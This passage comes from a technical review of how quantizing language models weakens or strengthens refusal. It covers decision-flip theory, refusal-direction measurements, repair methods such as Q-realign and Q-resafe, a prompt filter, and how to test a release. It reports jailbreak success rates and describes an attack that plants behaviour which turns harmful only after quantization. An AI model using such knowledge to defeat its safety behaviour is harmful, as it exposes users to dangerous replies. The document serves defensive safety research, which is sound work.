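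Measurements on other kinds of decision fit this pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the smaller of their two models gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for 90% of the answers that changed in its Q4_K_M build, 98% in an 8-bit floating-point build and all in its Q8_0 build. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that a small decision model had margins below 1 on 4% of items from its own task family and 59% of items from public test sets, and that this difference explained much of why compression changed more decisions on the public sets.

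The formula can also be accurate. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested it on two models that fill in many tokens at once, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. With s fitted to the data, the predicted flip rates differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other. Among near-ties, 47% and 51% of tokens flipped, close to the 50% expected by chance.

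There is less evidence on refusal itself. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared real 4-bit error with random weight noise, using the margin at the first token of the reply. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that broke were the ones that had been weakest in the original model.

### Why perplexity barely moves

Narrow margins explain why some decisions flip, and Felicio gives a mathematical reason why a general measure such as KL divergence may not register the error. If rounding shifts a model's logits by a small amount, the margin between the top two tokens changes in proportion to that amount, but the KL divergence grows with its square. Halving the shift therefore halves the change in the margin but cuts the divergence to a quarter.

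Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B look similar. With half the real rounding error, the model's loss on the original model's replies rose by 0.005 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of log-probability), about an eighth of the 0.038 rise with the full error. Yet compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by more than half as much as it did with the full error.

Benchmark scores stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In 372 compressed or perturbed copies of models, Felicio looked at the positions where the top two tokens were close. In the median copy, 50.4% of the shifts favoured the runner-up, so the errors favoured the two tokens almost equally. But this was ordinary text, such as mathematics problems and Wikipedia articles, where the decisions have little in common. Refusals tend to share the same few opening words and, as Arditi and colleagues found, a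 direction in the activations. An error that pushes one refusal towards compliance may therefore push many others the same way. This is an inference that these studies did not test, but it would explain how a single build can change in how it refuses while its benchmark scores hardly move.

### Where the noise model fails

The formula predicts which decisions are fragile better than it predicts how many will flip. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested it on reward models, which score replies so that a developer can choose between them. Here the margin is the difference between two replies' scores. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantizer, at least 89% of flips had a margin smaller than 2s. Margins were that small in 24.9% of decisions by a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 7.0% of decisions by an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, which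 may help explain why small models change more.

But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases. For one build of a 1B Llama model, it predicted a flip rate of 7.3%, but the actual rate was 3.8%. For chat models acting as judges, it sometimes predicted too few. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge flipped 37.6% of its decisions, against a predicted 23.6%. Some of those decisions had margins of three to five times s, where Gaussian noise should flip almost none. Razan and Shivam's noise model also predicted too few flips, according to Kaya.

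One reason may be that s varies between prompts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that web texts with large errors under one method tended to have large errors under the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. Activation sizes in the original model partly predicted which texts these were. If harmful requests differ from ordinary text in this respect, a value of s measured on Wikipedia will be wrong for them.

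Xu and colleagues use the margin model to explain why refusal can survive an 8-bit attention cache and then collapse at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the rounding step 17 times larger, so a refusal with a margin-to-noise ratio of 8, which is practically safe, would drop to 0.47 and flip about 32% of the time. If many refusals have similar margins, they become vulnerable together. Xu and colleagues present this as intuition, not a formal result. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, and noise with an average of zero can't flip a decision more than half the time, however large it is. Something must have pushed most of the model's decisions in the same direction, or broken it so badly that its output can no longer be described as a choice between refusing and answering.

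Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (August 2026) allow for such a push in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. *Sirius-Tiamat* summarises their rule, which predicted flip rates for 16 language models, as

m′ ≈ c × m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantization and c is usually below 1. Shrinking a margin doesn't flip it, because a smaller positive number is still positive. It does leave the decision more exposed to noise. With a ratio of 1, the chance of a flip is 16%, and it rises to 24% if the margin shrinks by 30% and the noise stays the same.

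The offset b determines the direction of the changes. If c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 becomes an answer, and no answer becomes a refusal. With b = +0.4, some answers become refusals instead. Kaya adds that Wu and colleagues found different effects on different kinds of decision, so a value of b measured on quiz questions may not apply to refusal.

It is still unclear how general the rule is. When *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the line to half of its test items, it predicted the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 points at every bit width. But Shewale and colleagues found that adding c and b to the plain noise model improved predictions in only 17 of their 30 cases.

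### Damage to the refusal direction

Rounding might instead damage the direction in the activations that controls refusal. Chhabra and Khalili tested this in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compressed Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, recalculated the refusal direction in each copy and compared it with the original's. They also pruned the models, setting half of the weights to zero:

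| Compression | Llama-2-7B, cosine with original | Llama-3-8B, cosine with original |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() (8-bit quantization) | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda pruning, safety calibration text | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Wanda pruning, ordinary calibration text | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Pruning of the smallest weights | 0.337 | – |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of only about 8 degrees. The best layer and token position for measuring the direction also stayed the same in all four quantized models. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this stability makes quantization safer than pruning, but they give no attack success rates for the quantized models, so their paper doesn't show that those models kept their refusals.

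The cosine is also a poor guide to the pruned models' behaviour. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had almost the same cosine, 0.337 and 0.351, but on plain harmful requests the first had an attack success rate of 60% and the second 17%, compared with 16% for the original. These rates come from a phrase search, so gibberish may account for some of the 60%. The low cosines may partly reflect where the researchers measured, because in every pruned model with a cosine below 0.9, they had selected the direction at a different token position from the original's.

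Refusal can also weaken while the direction stays the same. Suppose harmful prompts average 6 along the direction and harmless ones 1, and the model refuses anything above 3. It therefore refuses a jailbreak prompt at 3.2. If rounding lowers every prompt's value by 0.5, the averages become 5.5 and 0.5. The difference between them, which defines the direction, is still 5, so the direction hasn't changed. But the jailbreak prompt is now at 2.7, so the model answers it.

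The orientation of the direction is therefore separate from how strongly a prompt activates it. Kadadekar's audit fits this distinction, since it found a cosine above 0.97 even in builds that had lost many refusals. Activation is the more promising measure. Kaya found that the real error and its mirror image had opposite effects on activation, but several builds with lower activation didn't become more compliant.

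### Damage to safety-critical weights

A few weights may matter much more for refusal than for ordinary tasks. Chhabra and Khalili cite work by Wei and colleagues (2024) that found safety-related components to be sparse, and their own pruning results offer some support. Wanda keeps the weights that are large and receive large inputs on the calibration text, so changing the text changes which weights survive. The researchers calibrated it once with harmful instructions paired with refusals, and once with ordinary instructions. They then attacked the models with strings of text designed to defeat refusal:

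| Attack success rate | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 1% |
| Pruned, safety calibration text | 13% | 4% |
| Pruned, ordinary calibration text | 24% | 13% |

Taking refusals into account when choosing which weights to remove preserved more safety in both models. But the harmful calibration requests came from the same benchmark as the test requests, and removing half of a model's weights is far more drastic than rounding them.

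The evidence is weaker for quantization. Kadadekar found more rounding error in safety-related neurons, but the excess was the same in builds that looked safe as in dangerous ones. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) mention in *Silent Alarm* that restoring the 16-bit weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour, but they don't give figures or compare those layers with the same number chosen at random. The number of weights that refusal depends on may also vary between models. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* describes a range from concentrated to distributed refusal, and attributes the differences between models to post-training rather than architecture.

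Kaya's mirror-image test counts against any explanation based purely on damage. If refusal weakened only because safety-critical weights had become inaccurate, the mirror image should weaken it about as much, but it moved compliance in the opposite direction in both models. Changes to safety-critical weights may still account for most of the effect, but then the direction of each change matters as well as its size.

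### Failure to recognise danger

A build might also stop refusing because it no longer recognises a request as dangerous. In July 2026, Prosvirnin and colleagues looked for this by examining each model just before it began to reply. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal state makes available for later output. At each layer, they counted how many of the top 100 tokens were on a list of 170 safety words covering refusal, risk and illegality.

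Their recognition score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The harmful set had 313 requests, and the harmless set had 320 that merely sounded alarming. The team also generated replies, scored their harmfulness with a separate model and counted refusals with a phrase search. These are the results at 16, 8 and 4 bits (the scores for quantized builds follow from the published differences):

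| Model | Recognition score | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 / 0.896 / 0.854 | 20.4% / 20.1% / 18.8% | 38.3% / 35.1% / 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 / 0.974 / 0.969 | 4.8% / 3.8% / 4.8% | 70.6% / 72.5% / 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 / 0.980 / 0.973 | 6.7% / 7.3% / 5.4% | 75.4% / 76.0% / 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 / 0.976 / 0.975 | 2.2% / 0.3% / 2.2% | 95.8% / 95.8% / 96.2% |
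| Qwen3-4B without its refusal direction | 0.593 / 0.604 / 0.679 | 90.4% / 89.8% / 87.5% | 0% / 0.3% / 0% |

Quantizing to 8 bits hardly affected recognition. At 4 bits, only Qwen3-1.7B showed a clear loss. It also produced slightly fewer harmful replies and refused slightly more often. Each of these changes amounts to about five or six prompts and may be chance, but neither suggests that weaker recognition led to weaker refusal.

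A second score, based on words that signal willingness to help, moved towards harmful prompts in all three ordinary Qwen models at 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this the main vulnerability of quantized models, but the share of harmful replies didn't rise in any of their six 4-bit builds. Those six include a safety-tuned Qwen3-4B that the table leaves out.

In the model edited to remove its refusal direction, 4-bit rounding raised the recognition score. The paper suggests that rounding partly erased that precise edit, and describes refusal as partly restored. But the phrase search found no refusals at 4 bits, and only about nine fewer prompts got harmful responses.

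The score also doesn't clearly separate recognition from the intention to refuse, because its word list covers both. A model that detects an illegal request but is about to help anyway may have few of those words ready to output. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a test of recognition would have to measure the harmfulness direction alone.

### Why some builds refuse more

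Any complete explanation has to account for builds that became stricter. The competing explanations also make different predictions about Kaya's mirror-image error and about harmless requests:

| Proposed cause | Can a build refuse more harmful requests? | Mirror-image error | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margins, noise with no lean | Yes, if most of the original's narrow decisions were answers | Similar shift | Usually rise, since most narrow decisions were answers |
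| Narrow margins with a shared offset | Yes | Opposite shift | Move the same way as for harmful requests |
| Changed activation of the refusal direction | Yes | Opposite shift | Move the same way |
| Damage to safety-critical weights | No | Similar loss | Fall |
| Lost recognition of danger | Only if the build refuses indiscriminately | Similar loss | Can rise while harmful requests get through |
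| *Kaya's results* | *Yes, in Llama-3.2-3B* | *Opposite shift in both models tested* | *Moved the same way in all three models* |

The last cell rests on fairly weak evidence. 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became stricter with both harmful and harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Qwen3-4B became more willing to answer both, by 3.8 points for harmful prompts and 8.6 for harmless ones, though the change for harmful prompts wasn't significant after correction. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often when Kaya supplied the opening. In a separate test, its refusal rate on safe requests fell by 6.4 points, which wasn't significant either. Still, these results look more like a change in how readily the models refuse than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

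A shared offset and a change in activation fit best, and they may be two descriptions of the same thing. Neither predicts which way a new build will go. For a small error, the change in a margin is approximately

Δm ≈ Σ gᵢ × eᵢ

where eᵢ is the rounding error in weight i and gᵢ is how much the margin changes per unit of that weight. Take the four errors from the earlier example, −0.02, 0, −0.03 and −0.04, and suppose the sensitivities are 5, −2, 1 and −4. The margin rises by 0.03. The mirror image lowers it by 0.03. The shuffled errors, −0.04, −0.03, 0 and −0.02, lower it by 0.06, although they are the same four numbers in a different order.

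In a real model, the total is the sum of billions of these terms, many of which cancel, so neither the size of the error nor the damage to a few important neurons determines its sign. The sign also depends on the prompts, because the sensitivities differ between requests. Calculating them requires the original model, the exact build and a set of harmful requests, and the formula becomes less reliable as the error grows.

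Shewale and colleagues also found the direction of change hard to predict. When they gave chat models persuasive wrong answers to judge, the same 4-bit quantizer made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to accept them and Mistral-7B less likely. The average change in margins on one set of comparisons didn't reliably predict the direction of harm on another. The flip rate was easier to predict. Counting flips on 200 problems predicted the rate on the rest of the same data to within about one percentage point, more accurately than the Gaussian formula did.

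## Can refusal be preserved during conversion or restored afterwards?

Several methods reduce the number of harmful replies from quantized models, but they may do so partly by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. The four teams whose methods change the build itself didn't measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. They also tested only models with about 7 billion parameters or more, which are too big for most phones.

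Two of the methods change what the quantizer minimises. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect a chat model's safety training, and *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs damage from earlier fine-tuning. Critical Weight Protection (Al Hakim and colleagues) keeps some weights at 16 bits. Q-resafe (Chen and colleagues) retrains a finished build. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter in front of the build without changing it.

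| Method | When it acts | Repair or training data | Safety test data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive alignment loss | During calibration | 128 WikiText samples | SafetyBench, AdvBench | 26 minutes on an A100 |
| Q-realign | During calibration | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts | AdvBench | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 |
| Critical Weight Protection | When choosing precisions | 128 examples from each of four datasets | Four safety benchmarks | Gradients for 512 examples |
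| Q-resafe | After conversion | Paired replies from the original and the build | AdvBench | 1.2 GPU hours |
| LiteLMGuard | Before each reply | Labelled prompts | AdvBench, Behaviors | About 135 milliseconds per prompt |

Each method's developers reported these figures, although Al Hakim and colleagues also re-implemented part of Q-resafe. QuadA acts earlier than these methods, by retraining the original model. Per-Channel Reduction deals only with the attention cache.

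### Steering the rounding error

Reconstruction error, which quantizers usually minimise, is the same for a rounding error and its mirror image, even though the two can move refusal in opposite directions. Wee and colleagues replace it with a *contrastive alignment loss*, which compares the build with the chat model and also with the base model from before safety training:

loss = KL(chat ‖ build) − α × KL(base ‖ build)

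The KL(chat ‖ build) term pulls the build's predictions towards the chat model's. Subtracting KL(base ‖ build), weighted by α = 0.75, pushes them away from the base model's. To reduce noise, the first term uses only the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second uses only the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models.

The quantizer adjusts rotations and scalings instead of retraining weights. Without rounding, the rotations and scalings would cancel out exactly, as SmoothQuant's factors do, so adjusting them can only change the rounding errors.

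Suppose a reply can open with either a refusal or an answer. The chat model refuses with a probability of 90% and the base model with a probability of 20%. Here is the loss for three possible builds:

| Build's probability of refusing | KL(chat ‖ build) | KL(base ‖ build) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.83 | −0.59 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |

KL(chat ‖ build) alone is lowest when the build matches the chat model, but the contrastive loss is lowest for the strictest build. The push term can grow without limit as the probability of an answer approaches zero, so, contrary to the paper's appendix, an exact copy of the chat model does not give the lowest possible loss when α is 1. The unbounded push term may be why perplexity rose to about 69,000 when Wee and colleagues set α to 1 and used the whole vocabulary. For the same reason, the method could make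 a build refuse more than its original, so it particularly needs a test for over-refusal.

On SafetyBench, the source of the main results, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6%. Converted to 4 bits with the same quantizer each time, it scored 57.2% with a squared-error objective, 58.0% with ordinary KL divergence and 60.1% with the contrastive loss. The gains over the best competing quantizer were smaller for Llama-2-7B (48.9% to 49.7%) and Qwen2-7B (66.5% to 66.8%). The team also used SafetyBench scores on Llama-3.1-8B to compare settings, so 60.1% is the best of several attempts. With α at 0.5, the score was 58.1%.

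SafetyBench is a weak test of refusal because its questions are multiple-choice. On those about offensiveness, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% and the chat version only 56.8%. Wee and colleagues also report that their method gave Qwen2-7B the best combination of SafetyBench score and attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, which tests written replies. The calibration text, WikiText, didn't resemble the test prompts, but it also contains nothing to refuse, and the differences between the base and chat models on it probably reflect chat training in general more than refusal.

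Adding the new loss increased the time needed to optimise Llama-2-7B only from about 22 minutes to 26, and the adjustments fold into the weights without enlarging the file. The method requires the base model, which developers of open models often publish. The bigger obstacle for edge devices is that Wee and colleagues tested only 4-bit weights with 4-bit activations, a format that raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by 16%. They left weight-only formats such as AWQ for future work.

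### Repairing fine-tuning damage while quantizing

People often fine-tune a chat model for their own task before converting it, and this fine-tuning can damage refusal far more than quantization does. After Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions with 10% harmful examples mixed in, the model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of AdvBench requests. With no harmful examples in the mix, the figure was 3.1%.

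In the original chat model, harmful and harmless prompts produced clearly separate activations in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning moved the two groups closer together, and Q-realign uses quantization to move them apart again. It starts by fitting a linear classifier to each layer of the chat model from before fine-tuning, which takes about ten minutes on a CPU. The quantizer then adjusts its scaling and clipping layer by layer, with a different loss for each kind of prompt:

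harmless prompts: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful prompts: λ × log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + b)))

Here h is the activations, W is the weights, and hats mark rounded values. The classifier's score is v·ĥ + b, with higher scores indicating harm, and λ sets how much the harmful prompts count. For harmless prompts, the loss is ordinary reconstruction error. For harmful prompts, the loss falls as the score rises. A score of −1, on the harmless side, gives a loss of 1.31λ, while a score of 3 gives 0.05λ. The quantizer uses 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, and nobody has to write refusals.

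These are the results for three models after fine-tuning with 10% harmful examples:

| Model | Harmful replies, before → after Q-realign | MMLU, before → after Q-realign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |

(The paper gives conflicting descriptions of whether the "before" models were already quantized, but 8-bit rounding alone would be unlikely to produce such large improvements.)

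The best competing defence for Llama-2-7B left 15.0% of replies harmful. The harmful repair prompts came from BeaverTails and the test requests from AdvBench, so the model wasn't just learning the test requests. But both sets consist mainly of plainly harmful requests, and MMLU doesn't measure whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. With only 50 harmless prompts to hold the activations in place, Q-realign could easily make the models more likely to refuse such requests too.

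The share of harmful prompts in the calibration set also matters. When it fell from 75% to 50%, harmful replies from Llama-2-7B rose from 8.7% to 15.8%. When the set contained only harmful prompts, the model produced incoherent text.

An individual could run Q-realign on one graphics card. It took 1.4 hours and 7 GB of memory for a 7B model on an A6000, and about 40 minutes on a faster RTX 4090. But those results are for 8-bit weights and activations. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which is closer to what people run on laptops, 13.6% of replies were harmful and the MMLU score fell to 45.4%. With both at 4 bits, only 2.9% of replies were harmful, but the MMLU score was 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly don't count this last result as a success.

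The Q-realign paper doesn't test the method on a chat model damaged only by rounding. The same loss functions might work there, since they don't depend on how the activations moved. Converting the repaired model to a GGUF format would round it again on a different grid, which could undo some of the repair.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection starts from AWQ and leaves selected weights at their original precision. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight θ by

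SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β × I_gen(θ)

where I is the weight's *sensitivity*, the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. They measure I_safe on AdvBench and I_gen on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and normally set β to 1. A weight with a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 3 scores 2. One with sensitivities of 6 and 8 scores −2, so it is more likely to be rounded even though it matters more for safety. The final ranking adds a fairness score, calculated in much the same way from stereotype data and Wikipedia.

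The method keeps 60% of weights at 16 bits by default. This table shows what that does to the size of a model, along with the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI. The sizes follow by arithmetic and leave out the scale factors and the record of which weights are which:

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Size at 3 billion weights | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain AWQ) | 4.0 | 1.5 GB | 9.0% |
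| 20% | 6.4 | 2.4 GB | 6.7% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 3.3 GB | 7.0% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.2 GB | 7.3% |
| All (original) | 16.0 | 6.0 GB | 9.7% |

At the default setting, the protected build is larger than an ordinary 8-bit build, which needs about 3.2 GB and hardly changed refusal in most audits. Only the 20% setting saves a useful amount of memory compared with the 8-bit build.

All three protected builds also had a lower ASR than the original, which is odd because keeping more weights unchanged should bring a build closer to it. The gap is only seven to nine harmful replies out of 300 requests, so it could be chance.

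The gains in other languages are too large to be due to chance. With 60% of its weights protected, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 66.1% of Korean requests in MultiJail, compared with 9.6% under plain AWQ and 15.2% for the original. The original's Korean replies were 26% unsafe and 58% invalid, meaning nonsensical or irrelevant. Even if every unsafe reply became safe, about half of the 51-point gain over the original would have to come from previously invalid replies. In Arabic, the share of safe replies rose from 31.9% to 89.1%. It is hard to see how leaving weights unchanged could do this, so some other difference in the set-up, such as the prompt format, may be responsible.

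A good control would be to reverse the SafeScore so that the wrong weights are protected, or to protect randomly chosen weights. Either test would show how much the score itself contributes. Al Hakim and colleagues ran the reversed test for fairness, and the build did worse than plain AWQ. The test requests came from different sets than AdvBench, which counts in the method's favour, but they were still mostly harmful requests of a similar kind. The paper's test of general usefulness, AlpacaEval, isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

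The method is also poorly suited to on-device formats. It can mix 16-bit and 4-bit weights anywhere in a matrix, whereas GGUF files use one format for each matrix and phone NPUs need regular blocks of integers. Ranking whole matrices by their SafeScore would suit GGUF better, since formats like Q4_K_M already use more bits for certain matrices.

### Patching a finished build

Q-resafe needs the original, the build and a set of prompts. It runs both models on every prompt and labels the original's reply as the better one, so nobody has to write or rate replies. It then trains the build on these pairs with DPO. For one pair, the loss is

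loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_original − Δ_build))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Δ_original is the change in the log-probability of the original's reply since patching began, and Δ_build is the change for the build's own earlier reply. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.01, raising Δ_original to 50 and lowering Δ_build to −50 reduces the loss to 0.31.

This makes the data easy to produce, but it treats every difference from the original as a mistake. In Kaya's test of 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the original complied with 33 prompts that the quantized build did not. Pairs from those prompts would teach the build to comply with harmful requests. That makes sense if the aim is to match the original, but a developer who wants a safer build should leave those pairs out.

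To save time, Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem to matter most. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight multiplied by its gradient, a measure called SNIP, and by default updates the top 60%. It recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps because the ranking changes during training. The updates come from a small add-on, which Q-resafe rounds to the build's format and adds to the stored weights.

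Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights updated in 4-bit Llama-2-7B, using ordinary conversations as the patching prompts. MT-Bench is a general test of conversation, scored from 1 to 10:

| Weights updated | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
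| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Updating every weight gave the best MT-Bench score as well as the lowest ASR, so selecting which weights to update mainly saves time, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid harming the model's usefulness. In another test, ordinary DPO reduced a QLoRA build's ASR to 2.4% in 3.8 GPU hours, and Q-resafe did the same in 1.2.

Without the patch, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.2%, almost the same as QLoRA's in the paper's main results, so fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage. A separate test on plain bitsandbytes builds is more relevant to ordinary post-training quantization. In that test, the patch cut the ASR from 23.9% to 5.5% for the 4-bit NF4 format and from 19.2% to 5.2% for an 8-bit format, although 19.2% is surprisingly high for 8 bits.

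For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, much as Critical Weight Protection does. They tested Llama-2-7B under several sampling settings:

| Sampling setting | Original | 4-bit AWQ | With selected weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 25.0% |

(Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens. The paper's text compares AWQ's 42.4% with the original's 29.8%, which come from different settings.)

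Protecting the weights returned the ASR almost exactly to the original model's level, as preservation should. However, if the default share of 60% also applied here, the build would have the same size problem as Critical Weight Protection.

Al Hakim and colleagues re-implemented this way of choosing weights on Llama-3.1-8B, but without the DPO patch. They tested three shares of weights kept at 16 bits. The ASR was 3.4% to 4.0% on Do-Not-Answer, compared with 6.0% for plain AWQ, and 8.0% to 9.3% on HEx-PHI, compared with 9.0%. At all three shares, SNIP had a lower ASR than their own score on Do-Not-Answer and a higher one on HEx-PHI, although they say their score outperforms SNIP.

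Q-resafe uses AdvBench both as its test set and as the source of its harmful patching examples. The 1.8% result avoids that overlap because its patching prompts were ordinary conversations. When the quantization data contained openly harmful examples from AdvBench, the unpatched builds had an ASR of 71% to 85%. The patched build's ASR was 13.5%, still far above the original's 0.3%.

Q-resafe keeps the build in a low-precision format. The patched 4-bit Llama-2-7B takes 3.5 GB, the same as an LLM-QAT build and 0.7 GB more than a QLoRA one. But each patch works for only one build, so a developer who offers several formats would have to repeat the process for each. Meta's "QLoRA" build of Llama 3.2 went through DPO after quantization, which shows that a large developer can fit this kind of training into a release.

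### Filtering requests outside the model

A filter can protect any build, even a sabotaged one, because it decides whether to block a request without relying on the chat model. Nakka and colleagues designed LiteLMGuard partly to counter an attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which a model behaves normally at 16 bits but harmfully once a user quantizes it. A repair that uses the 16-bit original's behaviour as a guide could miss such an attack, since the original may look safe.

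LiteLMGuard uses ELECTRA, a small language model fine-tuned to label each prompt as answerable or not. It labeled 97.75% of the prompts in its own test set correctly. The published error rates imply 11 mistakes in 488 prompts, with errors on 1.6% of one class and 2.9% of the other. The filter took 100 to 160 milliseconds per prompt on three Android phones, a delay most users would hardly notice.

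The team also tested the filter with seven quantized chat models running on phones. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe replies to more than 80% of direct harmful requests, as measured by a search for refusal phrases. Quantization may not be the cause, since a model can also refuse poorly at 16 bits. The filter cut unsafe replies by at least 87% on average and blocked every prompt from one jailbreak method that hides the request in a story. These prompts came from AdvBench and a second public set, separate from the filter's training data.

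Because most requests are harmless, even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 1.6% to 2.9% of the rest, it would block about 160 to 290 harmless requests and at most 10 harmful ones. The false-alarm rate in an app could be higher or lower, since LiteLMGuard's test set was balanced between harmful and harmless requests. Any false alarms would add to the harmless requests that the chat model itself refuses.

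Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B can check replies as well as prompts, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. It needs more memory than a small classifier. At 4.5 bits per weight, a filter with a billion weights takes about 0.6 GB, a third of what the 3-billion-weight chat model it might protect takes at the same precision. At 16 bits, the filter would take 2 GB, more than the chat model at 4.5 bits.

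Meta also offers a quantized version of Llama Guard that uses less memory, but rounding can flip a filter's borderline decisions just as it can flip a chat model's. A developer therefore has to compare the quantized filter with its 16-bit original on both harmful and harmless requests, and should test it in every language the app supports. Once tested, the same filter can serve many builds of the chat model.

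## What should a deployment gate test, and is the test worth its cost?

A deployment gate should run the same prompts on the exact build that people will use and on the original unquantized model, and count how often each refuses harmful and harmless requests. With about 2,000 prompts, the test can usually rule out a drop in refusals of more than 5 percentage points in each of several settings. For a 3-billion-weight model, that takes under a day of computing and a few days of labelling by two people. The test is worth that effort for an app with many users, but probably not for a hobbyist who uploads ten quantized versions in an evening. EU law doesn't clearly require anyone to run it on a model this small.

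### The build and what to compare it with

The runtime, chat template and temperature can all change refusal, so the developer should test the final file in the version of the runtime that will ship, on the target chip if possible. The test should use the app's own system prompt, template, cache format and sampling settings. Recording the file's checksum lets others confirm which build the results describe. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it, so testing only the unquantized model isn't enough.

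Template differences are easy to miss. Llama's chat template includes a date, which Kaya kept constant so that runs on different days would receive the same input. To compare two runtimes, Kaya sent both the same token ids, the numbers that stand for tokens. An app assembles its own input, but a developer can log the token ids each runtime receives and compare them before generating replies. If the ids differ, the comparison doesn't yet isolate the effect of quantization.

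The 16-bit original may not fit on the phone. The developer can run it on a larger computer and save its replies to compare with every later build, but any difference could then come from the change in runtime as well as the change in precision. Testing an 8-bit build on the phone helps separate the two, because it takes about half the space of the original and usually refuses much like it. If the 8-bit build's refusals also shift, the developer should suspect the template or the runtime. If only the 4-bit build's refusals shift, rounding is the likelier cause.

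An 8-bit build is an imperfect reference, though. Kaya's llama.cpp Q8_0 build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than the 16-bit version. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is large enough that the comparison should still include the 16-bit original wherever it will run.

A test at temperature 0 can hide harmful replies that users will sometimes get. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 plain harmful requests at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama. With one reply per request, a model judge found no successes. With 100 replies per request, the same judge counted a success on half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a harmful reply, the chance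 of at least one in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a jailbreak prompt on each independent attempt, the chance that it complies at least once is about 5% after five attempts and 60% after 90. Pressing "regenerate" takes no skill, so a gate should include some repeated attempts, such as ten replies to each of 100 jailbreak prompts.

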